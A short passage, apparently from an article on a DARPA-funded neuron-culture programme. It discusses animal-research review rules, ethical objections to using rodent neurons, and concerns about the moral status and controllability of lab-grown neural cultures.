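Using neurons from rodent embryos raises a further objection because it means killing animals, although Robbins and colleagues avoided this by growing organoids from mouse stem cells. The Army must review animal experiments, but DARPA told one questioner that work with purchased human stem-cell neurons would not need this review if it involved no animal research. A team using human neurons can therefore face fewer of the programme's checks than one using rat neurons, though its own institution may add others.

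Using neurons from another species would do little to resolve the concern about moral status, because whether a culture can feel presumably depends more on how its neurons are organised than on which animal they came from. Nor would it improve human control, since rat cultures drift too.
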